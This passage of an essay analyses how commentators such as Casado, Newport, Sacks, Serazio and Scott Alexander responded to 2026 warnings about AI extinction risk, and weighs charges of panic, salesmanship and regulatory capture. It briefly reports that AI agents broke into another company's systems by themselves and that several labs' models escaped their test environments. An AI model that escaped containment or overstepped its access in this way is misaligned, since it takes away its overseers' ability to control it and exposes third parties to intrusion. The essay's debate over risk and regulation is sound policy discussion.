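The journalist in The Star had thought it premature, perhaps even scaremongering, to write about AI as an existential threat, but took up the subject after the incidents. Newsom also did well on these tests, although he acted before them. He asked for an analysis, received one that defined evidence broadly, and signed a law a few months later.

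Casado gets a mixed result because he was open about his interests but never said how much understanding of marginal risk would be enough. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, reports that Casado admitted soon after the veto that, as a venture capitalist, he had "a bias" and should not have been "driving the conversation". His own example of a new kind of risk was the internet worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. An agent that breaks into another company's systems by itself is a close match, so his claim that AI's marginal risks were still "research questions and hypotheticals" is out of date, at least for hacking. He was still arguing from marginal risk in a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated*, but it is from before the incidents, so it can't show whether they changed his view.

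Bommasani and colleagues described the kind of evidence they wanted but did not say how much of it would be enough. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the 2024 article did not mention. A note added that October said only that some authors had "unlisted affiliations". The 2025 article in *Science* named such ties individually.

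Narayanan and Kapoor said that better-grounded forecasts could in principle change their view, and suggested measuring how AI affects real work. Their claim that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction looks weaker now. Cotra noted that people once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised. Companies have now done all three. These developments and the escapes are directly relevant to whether people could lose control of AI, even though nobody can convert them into a percentage.

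A person can reject warnings of extinction and still support regulation. Cal Newport, the computer scientist who called the warnings of Anthropic's employees "deranged", updated his position on policy in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He called OpenAI's experiment negligent and compared it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would finish without crashing. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such behaviour, but still wanted outside intervention to stop it.

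His technical doubts are less convincing. He wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models will not produce it. He dismissed self-improving AI as an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. But the idea now has some technical basis, since programmers rely on AI heavily enough to disrupt METR's experiment. One reader pointed out that the best models had scored below 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. The reader also noted that models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi family had escaped their test environments too, so the problem was not limited to two unusual companies. Such rapid progress makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", although solving a test does not prove that it is near.

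David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded to the warnings of September 2026 by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks refused to support a government approval process and argued that product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. Since he objected mainly to the remedy, it is unclear what evidence of danger would change his mind.

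Liability works reasonably well when a product harms a few people who can sue. It works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all for extinction. Sacks's answer also differs from that of other opponents of regulation. Casado had called SB 1047 the worst of the AI bills because it made developers liable. Europe has also adopted liability rules, which from 9 December 2026 treat standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault.

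### Where the climate parallel fails

Exxon's scientists described the danger of warming in private while the company used advertisements to tell the public it was doubtful. AI companies have done something closer to the opposite. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all publicly called for slower AI development. AI companies may still play down particular risks or oppose particular laws, as Google opposed SB 1047. But critics who assume the industry always denies the danger will misread many of its statements.

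Experts also disagree far more about extinction from AI than climate scientists do about whether humans are warming the planet. In the forecasting tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts alone was almost fifty times the lower-quartile estimate. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he is not worried, while the other two have become prominent campaigners on the risk. Reporters who gave equal space to both sides of the climate debate misled readers about the state of the science, but doing the same for AI extinction may describe it accurately.

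Opponents of AI regulation have little need to manufacture disagreement, because experts' estimates of the risk already range from near zero to above half. It is fair to point this out, but a mistake to conclude that the risk is low, since the range gives a reader no more reason to assume the low end than the high one.

Critics of AI warnings also focus more on the speakers' motives than critics of climate warnings do. People have accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win research grants, but suspicion is more natural toward the heads of AI companies because, unlike climate scientists, they sell what they warn about.

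### Charges of panic, salesmanship and regulatory capture

Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is evidence against a simple plan to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing, but not against coordination for other reasons. Even if the resignation was planned, that would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

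Michael Serazio, who studies media and advertising, accepted in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the risks may be real but argued that warnings also advertise the product, "intentional or not". A technology powerful enough to end civilization can presumably also do routine work such as answering a customer's email. He added that researchers and executives had issued similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

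Serazio's claim is about the effects of warnings, so Coxon's and Amodei's sincerity does not refute it. Researchers could test it by checking whether warnings lead companies to buy more AI or investors to pay more for shares. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings. A few days of trading prove little, but if the warnings worked as a sales pitch, we would expect shares to rise.

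Lennard's own complaint was that talk of extinction let executives avoid discussing data centres, military uses and other present harms just as public opposition to them was growing. The experiments that found little sign that such talk distracts readers did not cover executives, legislators or editors. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that journalists treat the people who build AI as experts on what it will do to society. He is right that skill at training models does not make someone good at predicting social change, but AI developers do have useful knowledge of how the models behave and how well anyone can control them, which is part of what the public needs to know.

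The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the motive charges together in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also found a record of Amodei discussing the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

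This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell products, though a founder can sincerely fear a technology for years and later profit from the fear. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized an earlier survey in the same series because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, and because AI researchers may share the same biases regardless of employer. Alexander also overstated Hinton's independence when he wrote that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

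If a financial interest discredits a warning, it must also discredit reassurance from LeCun, who runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, and Casado, who invests in the industry. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but not to dismiss it without checking.

The charge of regulatory capture, that big companies want rules that keep out smaller competitors, deserves more attention than the others because it could be true even if the danger is real and everyone is sincere. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Competitors who agree to limit what they produce do resemble a cartel, whatever their reasons. But each company may be unwilling to slow down alone if its rivals would overtake it. An agreement supervised by a public authority would address both problems better than a private one.

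SB 1047 does not fit the regulatory capture argument well, because it applied only to the largest models and Google opposed it. An expensive approval process could still favour companies that can afford lawyers, and a16z argues that uncertainty about regulation already helps established firms against startups. A legislature can address this by exempting small developers or paying for their assessments, without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.
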